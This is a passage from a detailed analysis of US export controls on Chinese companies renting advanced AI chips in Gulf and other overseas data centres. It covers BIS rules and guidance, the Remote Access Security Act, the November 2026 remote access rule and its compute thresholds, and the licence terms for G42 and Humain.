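| An Emirati or Saudi cloud company, in the Gulf | Yes, because of the destination | No, unless the delivery licence limited access |
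| A Malaysian or Indonesian cloud company, in its own country | No | No |
| An American cloud company, in the United States | No, because a domestic sale is not an export | No |

Under these rules, the legal treatment of servers that a Chinese company used in a Gulf data centre depended mainly on who owned them. If the company had bought the servers and was only leasing space and power, the seller should have had a licence to deliver to a China-headquartered buyer. If the building's operator owned the same servers and rented them out, the Chinese company could use them without a licence of its own, though its engineers might not notice any difference between the two arrangements.

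### The proposal to identify foreign cloud customers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that addressed renting directly. The proposal grew out of a January 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which told the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) combined that duty with a new one on AI.

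Each provider would have needed a customer identification programme, a set procedure for checking and recording who its foreign customers were. It would also have had to tell the government whenever a foreign customer used its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. FedScoop, a government technology news site, wrote that these reports would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address. The proposal did not define "large", and the Secretary of Commerce would have set the technical threshold later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

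These duties would have given the government information about Chinese customers without stopping them from renting. They would also have covered only part of the Gulf market, because they applied to US providers and foreign resellers of their services. The rule would have covered Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain and local companies reselling Amazon's capacity, but not the Emirati company Core42 when it rented out G42's own chips.

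BIS does not seem to have finalised the proposal. Tan still described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel in May 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that in June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Voluntary reporting would add much less if providers already had to report large training runs.

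### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It required a licence to send advanced chips to buyers in any foreign country, with some exceptions. BIS planned to judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted. It wanted the large clusters that can train the most advanced models to be in places with a comparatively low risk of diversion or misuse.

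The rule would have affected renting mainly through these licences and exceptions. A purchase like Indosat's in Jakarta would have needed one or the other, which would have given BIS an opportunity to set terms on who used the machines. The change would have been smaller in Saudi Arabia and the UAE, where sellers already needed licences.

The control on model weights could also have affected some rentals. If a Chinese company had trained a sufficiently advanced closed model in a US data centre and then downloaded the weights, it would have sent a controlled item out of the country. The download could have counted as an export, although renting the machines still would not have. Tan describes the rule's steps on cloud access as limited.

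Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS rescinded it in November 2026.

In guidance published on 13 May 2025, BIS also warned that sellers might need a licence to send chips to a cloud provider outside China. This applied if the seller knew that the provider would use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same could apply to switching chips already abroad to such training, and to Americans helping with it. BIS also said it might put foreign companies that did such training on the Entity List, its blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive US items.

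The guidance drew on existing weapons and military-intelligence controls, one of which BIS had applied to cloud services in 2009. It did not prohibit training a chatbot, a search engine or a financial model for a Chinese company, even on thousands of restricted chips. INF Tech says it does no research with military applications. If that is true, and the seller and Indosat had no reason to doubt it, the guidance did not make the Jakarta rental unlawful. A provider that did not know what its customer was training would also have been hard to prosecute, unless there were signs that it had avoided finding out.

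### The guidance of 31 May 2026

When BIS said that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters wondered whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too (Crowell & Moring, 2026). BIS had first placed that requirement in a part of the EAR that deals with end uses and end users. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule then moved it into the section that contained the new worldwide licence requirement.

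BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, that the headquarters requirement had never lapsed and applied everywhere outside the United States. Its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule covered only destination-based controls, in deals that involved no China-headquartered company. A seller that supplied chips without a licence to a Chinese company's Dubai subsidiary after May 2025, believing the requirement had lapsed, may therefore have broken the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring advises such companies to consider voluntarily disclosing possible violations to BIS.

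BIS was more lenient with chips already in place. The guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips, at least until further notice, if their activities were consistent with the EAR. It was about who received the chips, and Crowell & Moring mention no new duty for an operator that rented its own chips to a Chinese customer. So in the summer of 2026, BIS still distinguished between owning and renting as it had in 2023.

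### Limits written into export licences

BIS could restrict renting through licence conditions even while it held that renting was not exporting. A condition might bar the buyer from giving Chinese companies access to the chips, or require regular reports on its customers. If a buyer barred from giving access rents the chips to a Chinese company, it breaches the licence whether or not the rental is an export. BIS said in 2009 that access limits in a licence still applied after the computer became part of a cloud.

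According to Tan, BIS had not historically used this power over foreign data centres. He suggests that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat, and that leaving it open let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it something to threaten them with later. Tan's account seems too general for the Gulf, because Just Security reported limits on Chinese access in US licences for the UAE. BIS does not normally publish its licences, so outsiders cannot easily check how many contain such limits or how strict those limits are.

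BIS can also impose such conditions only through a licence. Sellers did not need a licence to deliver chips to Indosat in Jakarta, so BIS could not attach a limit. This is probably part of why the known rentals are in Southeast Asia and Japan. The July 2026 rule for the UAE mattered for the same reason. It let named Emirati companies receive chips without a licence, so BIS could no longer limit their customers through licence conditions on each new shipment.

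### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have tried to give BIS direct power over renting. The House of Representatives passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced a revised version, H.R. 2683, in April 2025, and the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records that the House passed the bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure for widely supported measures that requires a two-thirds majority.

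The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority over dual-use goods. The 2018 Act lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Tan says the bill would redefine exports to include remote access, but its text leaves that definition unchanged and adds remote access as another activity that BIS may control.

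The bill defines remote access by the following conditions:

- A foreign person uses an item that is subject to US jurisdiction.
- The person does so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

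An engineer in Hangzhou who logs in to a rented H100 in Riyadh would meet the first three conditions. The fourth depends on the Secretary, so the bill would not by itself prohibit any rental. BIS would have to write regulations first, and could choose not to. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS could also issue licences for remote access and impose penalties.

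The definition covers negligent as well as deliberate access, so BIS might be able to write rules that, unlike its usual end-use controls, do not require proof of knowledge. The bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. Before issuing regulations, the Secretary would have to inform the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee of the security risk and the likely effect on the US economy, but would not need their approval.

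FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank, argued in June that the bill was needed because BIS had no authority to require a licence when a Chinese company trained models on US chips remotely. Less than five months later, BIS began requiring licences to deliver chips to data centres that would serve Chinese companies. The argument is still right about the rental itself, which BIS has no clear power to license separately from the movement or transfer of the chips.

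The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August 2026. The Senate had evidently not passed it by early November, when Chinese AI companies were worried that it might. In June 2026 Lawler also tried to add the bill's text to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, through his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment does not seem to have reached a vote, since it is missing from House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, which lists the amendments the House considered for the defence bill.

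A Senate version, S. 3519, is narrower. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a site that tracks legislation, it covers only "foreign persons of concern", meaning governments, companies and people from China and a few other listed countries, and only cloud infrastructure services used from outside the United States. The House bill applies to any foreign person, so it would let BIS control a Saudi ministry's use of chips in Riyadh over a network as well as a Chinese company's. Gulf governments would have good reason to prefer the Senate's wording.

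### Why the bill would reach data centres inside the United States

Under current law, a Chinese company can also rent restricted chips in data centres in Virginia or Texas. Selling chips to a company in the United States for use there is not an export, even when the company has a foreign parent, because the chips never leave the country. It is not an in-country transfer either, because those by definition take place abroad. The remote access rule of November 2026 applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it does not cover these data centres.

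The House bill would cover them because its definition depends on where the user is in relation to the chip. A user in Shanghai who uses a chip in Virginia is accessing it from another location, so the definition applies even though the chip has never crossed a border. It also applies to a chip in Abu Dhabi, if that chip is subject to US jurisdiction.

Tan thinks Chinese companies are probably already renting chips in the United States, though he says there is much less information about this than about renting in Southeast Asia. He thinks they prefer third countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. He argues for addressing renting in the US and abroad together, since a company that can no longer rent abroad may turn to American data centres.

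The difference also matters for Gulf companies, because some are expanding into the United States. Humain plans to install some of the chips from its November 2025 agreement with Nvidia in American data centres. If it rented those chips to a Chinese company, the November 2026 rule would not apply, although it could apply to the same rental from its data centres in Saudi Arabia. Humain may have promised the Commerce Department not to accept such customers, and the controls on weapons-related services would still apply. Otherwise, BIS would need a new law, such as the House bill, to require a licence for the American rental.

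## Testing a rental against the November 2026 remote access rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for data centres outside the United States without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and added section 744.24 to the EAR. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to China-headquartered companies. The licence is still for the chips, as in every earlier rule, so an engineer in Hangzhou needs no licence to log in to a server in Riyadh. But the company that delivers the server, or later turns it over to the Chinese customer, may need one.

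Suppose that in January 2027 the hypothetical Singaporean firm with a parent in Hangzhou starts renting a neocloud's thousand chips in Abu Dhabi through a Dubai reseller. Suppose also that the chips are H100s and reached Abu Dhabi lawfully in 2026.

### The chip and the customer

Section 744.24 covers the chips in control-list entry 3A090 and the computers that contain them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It also covers versions that BIS lists elsewhere because they include encryption, and the associated software and technology. It excludes high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip, which is listed separately within the entry. The entry clearly includes H100s, so the section covers the thousand chips in Abu Dhabi.

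The rule still covers chips that are built into a foreign product. Normally, a foreign-made product can fall outside US jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25 per cent. Section 744.24 does not allow this "de minimis" exemption. If a Saudi company assembles its own servers around US-origin chips, the chips remain covered, and a reseller cannot rely on their small share of the servers' value if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

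The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 (arms-embargoed) country, which includes Russia, Iran and Cuba as well as China. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the rule as applying to data centres in arms-embargoed countries. Such a rule would hardly affect the Gulf.

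The rule covers direct and indirect access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company counts. The Dubai reseller and the customer's Singaporean registration therefore make no difference. An Emirati contractor that trained a model on a Chinese developer's behalf would be using the chips "for" the developer, even if the developer never held an account.

The test is less clear when a company has Chinese owners but no Chinese parent company. A Chinese fund's 30 per cent stake in an Emirati start-up would not normally make the start-up China-headquartered, although the rule requires data centres and exporters to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership and control. A company that its Chinese founders have moved to Singapore, leaving no parent in China, also seems to fall outside the headquarters test.

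### How many chips exceed the threshold

The control applies when access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The table shows how many chips that takes, using the speeds Nvidia and AMD publish.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia GB200, sold in 72-chip racks | 40,000 | 301 |
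| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Two conventions affect these numbers. BIS counts a chip's speed on dense matrices, but Nvidia often advertises its speed on sparse ones, which is twice as high because the chip can skip some of the work. With the advertised figure, about 380 H100s would appear to exceed the threshold, half the real number. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score. The B300 is about as fast as the B200 on 16-bit numbers but much faster on 4-bit ones, so it takes fewer B300s to reach the threshold.

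The H200 and MI325X figures are consistent with the January 2026 rule on sales to China, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security placed both chips below 21,000 TPP.

The thousand H100s in Abu Dhabi total about 15.8 million TPP, roughly a third over the threshold. Four GB200 racks hold 288 chips and stay under the threshold at about 11.5 million TPP, but a fifth rack exceeds it by raising the total to 14.4 million.

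The large rentals reported before November were far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta come to about 83 million TPP at the B200's speed, or seven times the threshold. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia come to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times. In the Gulf, the 334 B200s needed to reach the threshold would be 1.2 per cent of the roughly 27,000 GPUs that Humain said in October it would begin installing.

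TPP measures speed, so the length of a contract does not affect the result. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s for five years and stay below the limit, while one that rented 400 for a week would exceed it, despite getting less than 1 per cent as much computing.

It is less clear whether an operator must add its Chinese customers together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers in one passage to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in China, and in another to computing power for "companies" headquartered there. Suppose a data centre in Riyadh rents 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese firms. Each firm has 10.8 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they have 108 million. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to access at a data centre and refers to "customers" in the plural, which suggests adding them up. A cautious operator would do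 so until BIS settles the point.

### When several sites count as one

BIS adds up access across "linked data centres", so an operator cannot stay below the limit just by spreading a customer over several buildings. Data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, so the sites do not have to be on the same campus or, apparently, in the same country.

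Suppose the neocloud rents a Chinese customer 200 B200s in Abu Dhabi and 200 in Dubai. Each site supplies 7.2 million TPP. If the neocloud's software manages both sites as one pool and moves jobs between them, the total is 14.4 million and the customer is over the threshold. If the sites run as separate systems, the neocloud can argue that neither exceeds it.

Large cloud companies are more exposed to this provision than a neocloud with a single hall, because they usually build their regions from several linked sites so that customers' data can survive the loss of a building. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. It expects the threshold and how sites are added up to be key subjects in the public comments. An outsider can count the chips at a company's sites from announcements and satellite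 images, but will seldom know how the company's network assigns work to them.

### Knowledge, and changes after delivery

A supplier needs a licence only if, at the time of the transaction, it has knowledge, in the EAR's broad sense, that the chips will serve China-headquartered companies above the threshold. A server maker that sells to a Saudi operator with no sign of a Chinese tenant does not breach section 744.24 if the operator takes one on two years later.

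If a data centre starts supplying large volumes of computing power to Chinese companies after the chips have arrived, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever now has the chips took no part in the original sale. BIS treats the new customer as a change in end use, and therefore as an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not moved. It did not treat ordinary commercial renting this way in its 2009 and 2014 letters.

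The Abu Dhabi rental is a change of this kind, since the chips arrived in 2026 and the Chinese customer came in 2027. It is harder to say which company should apply, because BIS names the owner, the operator and any other party making the transfer as alternatives. Here the neocloud owns the servers, another company runs the building, and the reseller in Dubai chose the customer. The neocloud is the most natural applicant because it controls the servers, but it may know only that a reseller has reserved a thousand chips. If it deliberately avoids asking who will use them, BIS could infer that it knew.

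A permitted rental can also come to need a licence as it grows. A customer renting 250 B200s is under the limit, but its rental would need a licence if it added another 100. An Emirati customer's existing rental of a large cluster would presumably also need one if a Chinese group bought the customer, since its ultimate parent would then be in China.

American cloud companies have no general exemption. The rule excludes US-headquartered companies from one new licence requirement if someone reports the shipments, but that separate requirement covers chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that BIS named as diversion risks. Amazon would still have to apply section 744.24 to a Chinese customer in Bahrain, as would an Emirati company that can receive chips without a licence under the UAE rule.

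### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as training or running advanced models.

The exception is valuable to some of the largest Chinese renters. ByteDance could use 5,000 B200s in Bahrain to rank TikTok videos, and section 744.24 would not require a licence even though the cluster would have 15 times the threshold TPP. The seller would still need a licence to deliver the chips, under the separate requirement for shipments to Bahrain.

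The exception depends on the work the chips do, and a customer can use the same B200s to rank videos and later to train a language model. The exception would not cover the training. A contract that describes the service as "recommendation" can therefore be relied on only while that description is true, and the operator needs a way to detect when it no longer is. A customer may also run both kinds of work at the same time. Unless the operator can show which chips run only recommendations, it would be safer to count the whole cluster.

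If the Singaporean firm in the example wants to train a general-purpose model, the exception does not apply. The chips are covered, the parent company is in Hangzhou, and the rental is above the threshold. Someone in the chain therefore needs a licence if they know, or are nearly certain, who the customer is.

### Licences and the 90 days for existing services

BIS will review rental applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on selling chips to the same companies. If the Hangzhou firm's subsidiary tried to buy H200s for its own use in Dubai, the application would face a presumption of denial. An operator's application to rent it the same chips would not, so a Chinese company may still find it easier to get permission to rent than to buy. How much easier will depend on the licences BIS grants.

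Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold before 19 November have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. They must have the licence by then, so an application sent in early February would probably be too late. Under a separate provision, qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive.

The 90-day grace period applies to data centres that were "providing" the service before publication. A Chinese company that had reserved capacity during the rush in early November but not begun to use it would seem not to qualify. It is not known whether the provision matters in the Gulf, since nobody has documented an existing Chinese rental there that is large enough.

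Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This unusual sanction probably reflects a legal difficulty. BIS licenses exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and it is hard to identify a new transaction to license in a rental that began lawfully in 2025 and continues unchanged. But BIS can refuse the operator's next shipment, which few operators could accept because they expect to replace their chips every few years.

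Morrison Foerster object more broadly that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether Chinese companies' remote use of data centres was lawful before November. The usual view, as in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, is that it was lawful, and BIS's two opinion letters support that view.

In the rule's background, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the existing headquarters requirement as covering chips exported "for entities headquartered in" China. That wording could support a harsher view. If a company bought a cluster with one Chinese tenant already arranged, as Indosat reportedly did for INF Tech, someone could argue that the seller had exported the chips "for" that tenant and had needed a licence even before the new rule. The argument is weak, because it would mean that BIS's letters had been misleading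 for years, and it would leave little for section 744.24 to add. But an operator with a long-standing Chinese customer has reason to take legal advice before applying, since the application will describe what it has been doing.

The May 2026 guidance let data centres keep using chips they might have received without a valid licence, but only "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports of advanced computing*. The November rule may amount to that notice for a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

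### How much training fits under the threshold

A customer just at the threshold has 12,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 16 gives the number of 16-bit operations its chips can perform each second, in trillions:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second

Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum because chips wait for data and for each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, a reasonable figure for a well-run cluster, 90 days of training yields:

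7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

Training in 8-bit arithmetic would double this total without changing the TPP. On B300s, the 16-bit total would be about a third lower, because their high TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good comparison because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the training details. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, or word fragment, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run needed roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips but the same arithmetic speed. An operator would need a licence to supply that cluster to a Chinese company today because its chips total 32 million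 TPP.

But the run took only 2.79 million chip-hours. A customer with 758 H100s, just under the limit, could supply that many in 153 days. The threshold would have lengthened the run from about two months to five, a serious delay in a fast-moving industry, but would not have prevented it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a model as "frontier" if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, about 43 times what a threshold rental can perform in 90 days. The table compares four clusters on the same assumptions of 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation.

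| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental just at the threshold | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10.6 years |
| DeepSeek-V3's 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells, at B200 speed | 83 million | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 years |
| ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 36 days |

ByteDance's planned cluster could have trained a model of that size in little more than a month, while a customer under the threshold could not do so in any useful time. But better training methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so a fixed limit of 12 million TPP will allow more capable models each year.

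Much useful work needs far less computation than a full training run. Fine-tuning a model of DeepSeek-V3's size on ten billion tokens takes about 2.2 × 10^21 operations, which a threshold cluster could perform in roughly two hours. The cluster could also serve many users. Producing one token takes about two operations per active weight, so even at 10 per cent utilisation it could generate around a million tokens a second from such a model.

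### What the rule leaves out

Small rentals are the largest gap because the threshold applies to each data centre or linked group. A Chinese company could rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated providers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere, for a total of 3,000 chips and 108 million TPP, with no provider over the limit. Training one large model across ten sites is difficult because the chips must exchange results constantly, and ordinary connections between cities are much slower than the network inside a cluster. But the company could easily run a separate experiment at each site, or serve users from all ten sites. No provider would see the total unless the customer disclosed it.

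A Chinese company that loses access to a cluster in Abu Dhabi could also look for one in Texas, because section 744.24 does not cover data centres in the United States.

Using a finished model is different from renting the chips that run it. A company in Shanghai that pays to send questions to a model in a Gulf data centre receives text but does not control the hardware or the weights. Such ordinary use seems to fall outside the rule. A contract that reserved hundreds of chips to run one model for one Chinese company would be closer to "indirect access", and the operator would have reason to check. Chinese companies may also have trouble buying access to the best American models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies, like the government, are clamping down on methods that Chinese developers have relied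 on.

Nor does the rule affect models that Chinese companies have already trained abroad. They can keep using the weights they downloaded before November.

### Who wrote the rule, and first reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but said in its press release that the Treasury Department had written and directed it together with the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that someone else wrote.

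The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

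The origin of the rule matters to Gulf operators because BIS, which has to interpret it and decide on licences, may read an unclear phrase, such as the one about "an entity" or "companies", more narrowly than the Treasury intended. Commerce also issued the rule without the usual advance notice and public comment. According to Johnson, who describes the department as rushing, it relied on the 2018 Export Control Reform Act to do so.

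On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). Trump had just left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year, so the rule could become part of a wider trade deal.

Singapore's government was more cautious. Two of its ministries said they were consulting affected companies and "do not condone" firms that use links to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Malaysia had made a similar statement three days before the rule came out, during the Megaspeed scandal. Both countries are also on the new list of five that need licences for chip deliveries, so their companies face that requirement as well as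 the limits on Chinese customers.

The Gulf states are not among those five, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. A lower status would especially hurt the UAE, which gained its favoured status only in July.

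BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, about a month before the 90-day period for existing services ends. It can change the threshold or the method of counting afterwards, but the rule applies in the meantime.

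## Checking what each Gulf operator may receive and what it has promised

A data centre in the Gulf can lawfully obtain advanced US chips by two routes. Usually the seller gets an export licence, in which BIS can set terms about who uses the chips. Since July 2026, a buyer in the UAE may instead be on a BIS list of approved recipients. The seller then needs no licence, so BIS cannot use one to set such terms. The remote access rule applies to chips obtained by either route. Some operators have also made separate promises to the US government or to an American partner.

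### What G42 promised in its 2024 deal with Microsoft

In April 2024 Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the Emirati company G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. After consulting the US and UAE governments, the companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they described as binding and the first of its kind. They said it commits them to rules on security, export controls, responsible use of AI and customer checks.

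Despite its name, the agreement works mainly as a contract. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London over a breach. The US government would therefore depend on Microsoft, which earns money from the partnership, to notice a breach and act on it. The companies have described the agreement but do not appear to have published its full text, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what G42 must do when a Chinese company asks for capacity. It is also unclear how far the agreement covers chips G42 buys for itself.

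More is known about a later licence. Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had approved the export of chips to a Microsoft-run data centre in the UAE, on condition that Microsoft denied access to users including anyone physically in China, the Chinese government, and the staff of any organisation headquartered in China. A person in China can reach a data centre in the UAE only over a network, so the condition must have covered remote access. As reported, it had no minimum size, so renting even eight chips to a Chinese company would have breached it.

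The Axios report relied on unnamed sources, but it is the most specific account of how a Gulf licence treated Chinese customers. Microsoft said in November 2025 that earlier licences had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE, and that new ones allowed another 60,400. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so if Microsoft counts equivalents by arithmetic speed, the two amounts total about 410 million TPP, or 34 times the threshold in the remote access rule.

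### The May 2025 framework

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI and a five-gigawatt data-centre campus that G42 would build. The campus was to serve American cloud companies and other providers that the two governments approved. The White House said the UAE had agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against the diversion of US technology.

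These commitments do not clearly set a rule about Chinese customers. BIS held at the time that renting out chips was not exporting them, so a Chinese company that rented chips in Abu Dhabi was not clearly diverting them. Only approved providers may run a cloud on the campus, but that restriction does not determine whom they may serve. An operator that cites the framework as a safeguard should be able to show a more specific commitment of its own.

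The framework did not release any chips either, because the seller still needed a licence for each sale. Just Security recounts that approvals came slowly. Reuters reported that a draft of the framework would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

### The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Some accounts leave it unclear whether the limit applied to each company or to both together, but Just Security's estimate that the chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country makes sense only if it applied to each. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks draw roughly 140 kilowatts, so 35,000 chips need about 68 megawatts before cooling and other overheads, while half as many would leave most of a 100-megawatt site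 empty.

The approvals were much smaller than the companies wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain's 35,000 were about 6 per cent of the 600,000 it had announced. But they were more than enough for a Chinese customer to rent a large number of chips. About 223 of the newest Blackwells, or 0.6 per cent of either company's allotment, exceed the remote access threshold.

The Commerce Department said that both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It is unclear from this public wording whether they must refuse all Chinese customers, refuse only large ones, or simply report them. According to Just Security, the department also reportedly held back the sales until it had pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges. Just Security says that licences limited Chinese remote access in the UAE, but does not say the same of Saudi Arabia. It is therefore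 reasonable to infer from the Emirati licences that Humain is barred from serving Chinese customers, but this is not a documented term.

The Export Control Reform Act generally bars the government from disclosing licence information, including the detailed conditions, unless the Commerce Secretary finds that releasing it is in the national interest. The operators know their own terms because the EAR require a licence holder to pass on conditions in writing to the parties bound by them. A bank, investor or business partner can therefore ask Humain to show the clauses on customers and reporting.

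BIS has published one term of this kind, but for chip sales to China. Its January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026) requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties. BIS may well have required at least as much of G42 and Humain two months earlier. But because the policy covers buyers in China, it cannot show which remote users BIS allows in the Gulf.

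### Who may receive chips under the UAE rule

The UAE rule took effect on 10 July 2026. It moved the country out of D:4 and D:3 (the group for chemical and biological weapons) and into A:5. BIS's reasons, given in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, include the UAE's help in the war with Iran, its investments in the United States and its own export control system. According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), BIS also relied on the May 2025 framework.

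The UAE's change of country group alone would have opened chip sales to every company there except those headquartered in China, because BIS was by then enforcing the destination-based controls only for countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in a favoured group. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) describes the same exemption for the middle tier of chips. BIS therefore kept the licence requirement for the UAE and lifted it only for recipients on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* describes the rule the same way.

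The list covers the following recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees.
- G42, including G42 Cloud Technology LLC, and Core42 Technology Projects LLC.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

A state-owned Emirati company needs its own entry to buy chips freely, so Just Security goes too far in suggesting that state-backed Emirati companies in general can now do so. The American companies' entries cover their subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one cloud company, and Core42 has a separate entry. G42's approval may therefore not cover deliveries to other parts of the group.

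Other companies can apply to join. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS must tell the applicant within five more days. BIS says it will consider each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", but it has not published a minimum standard for screening customers. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* notes that the process is untested.

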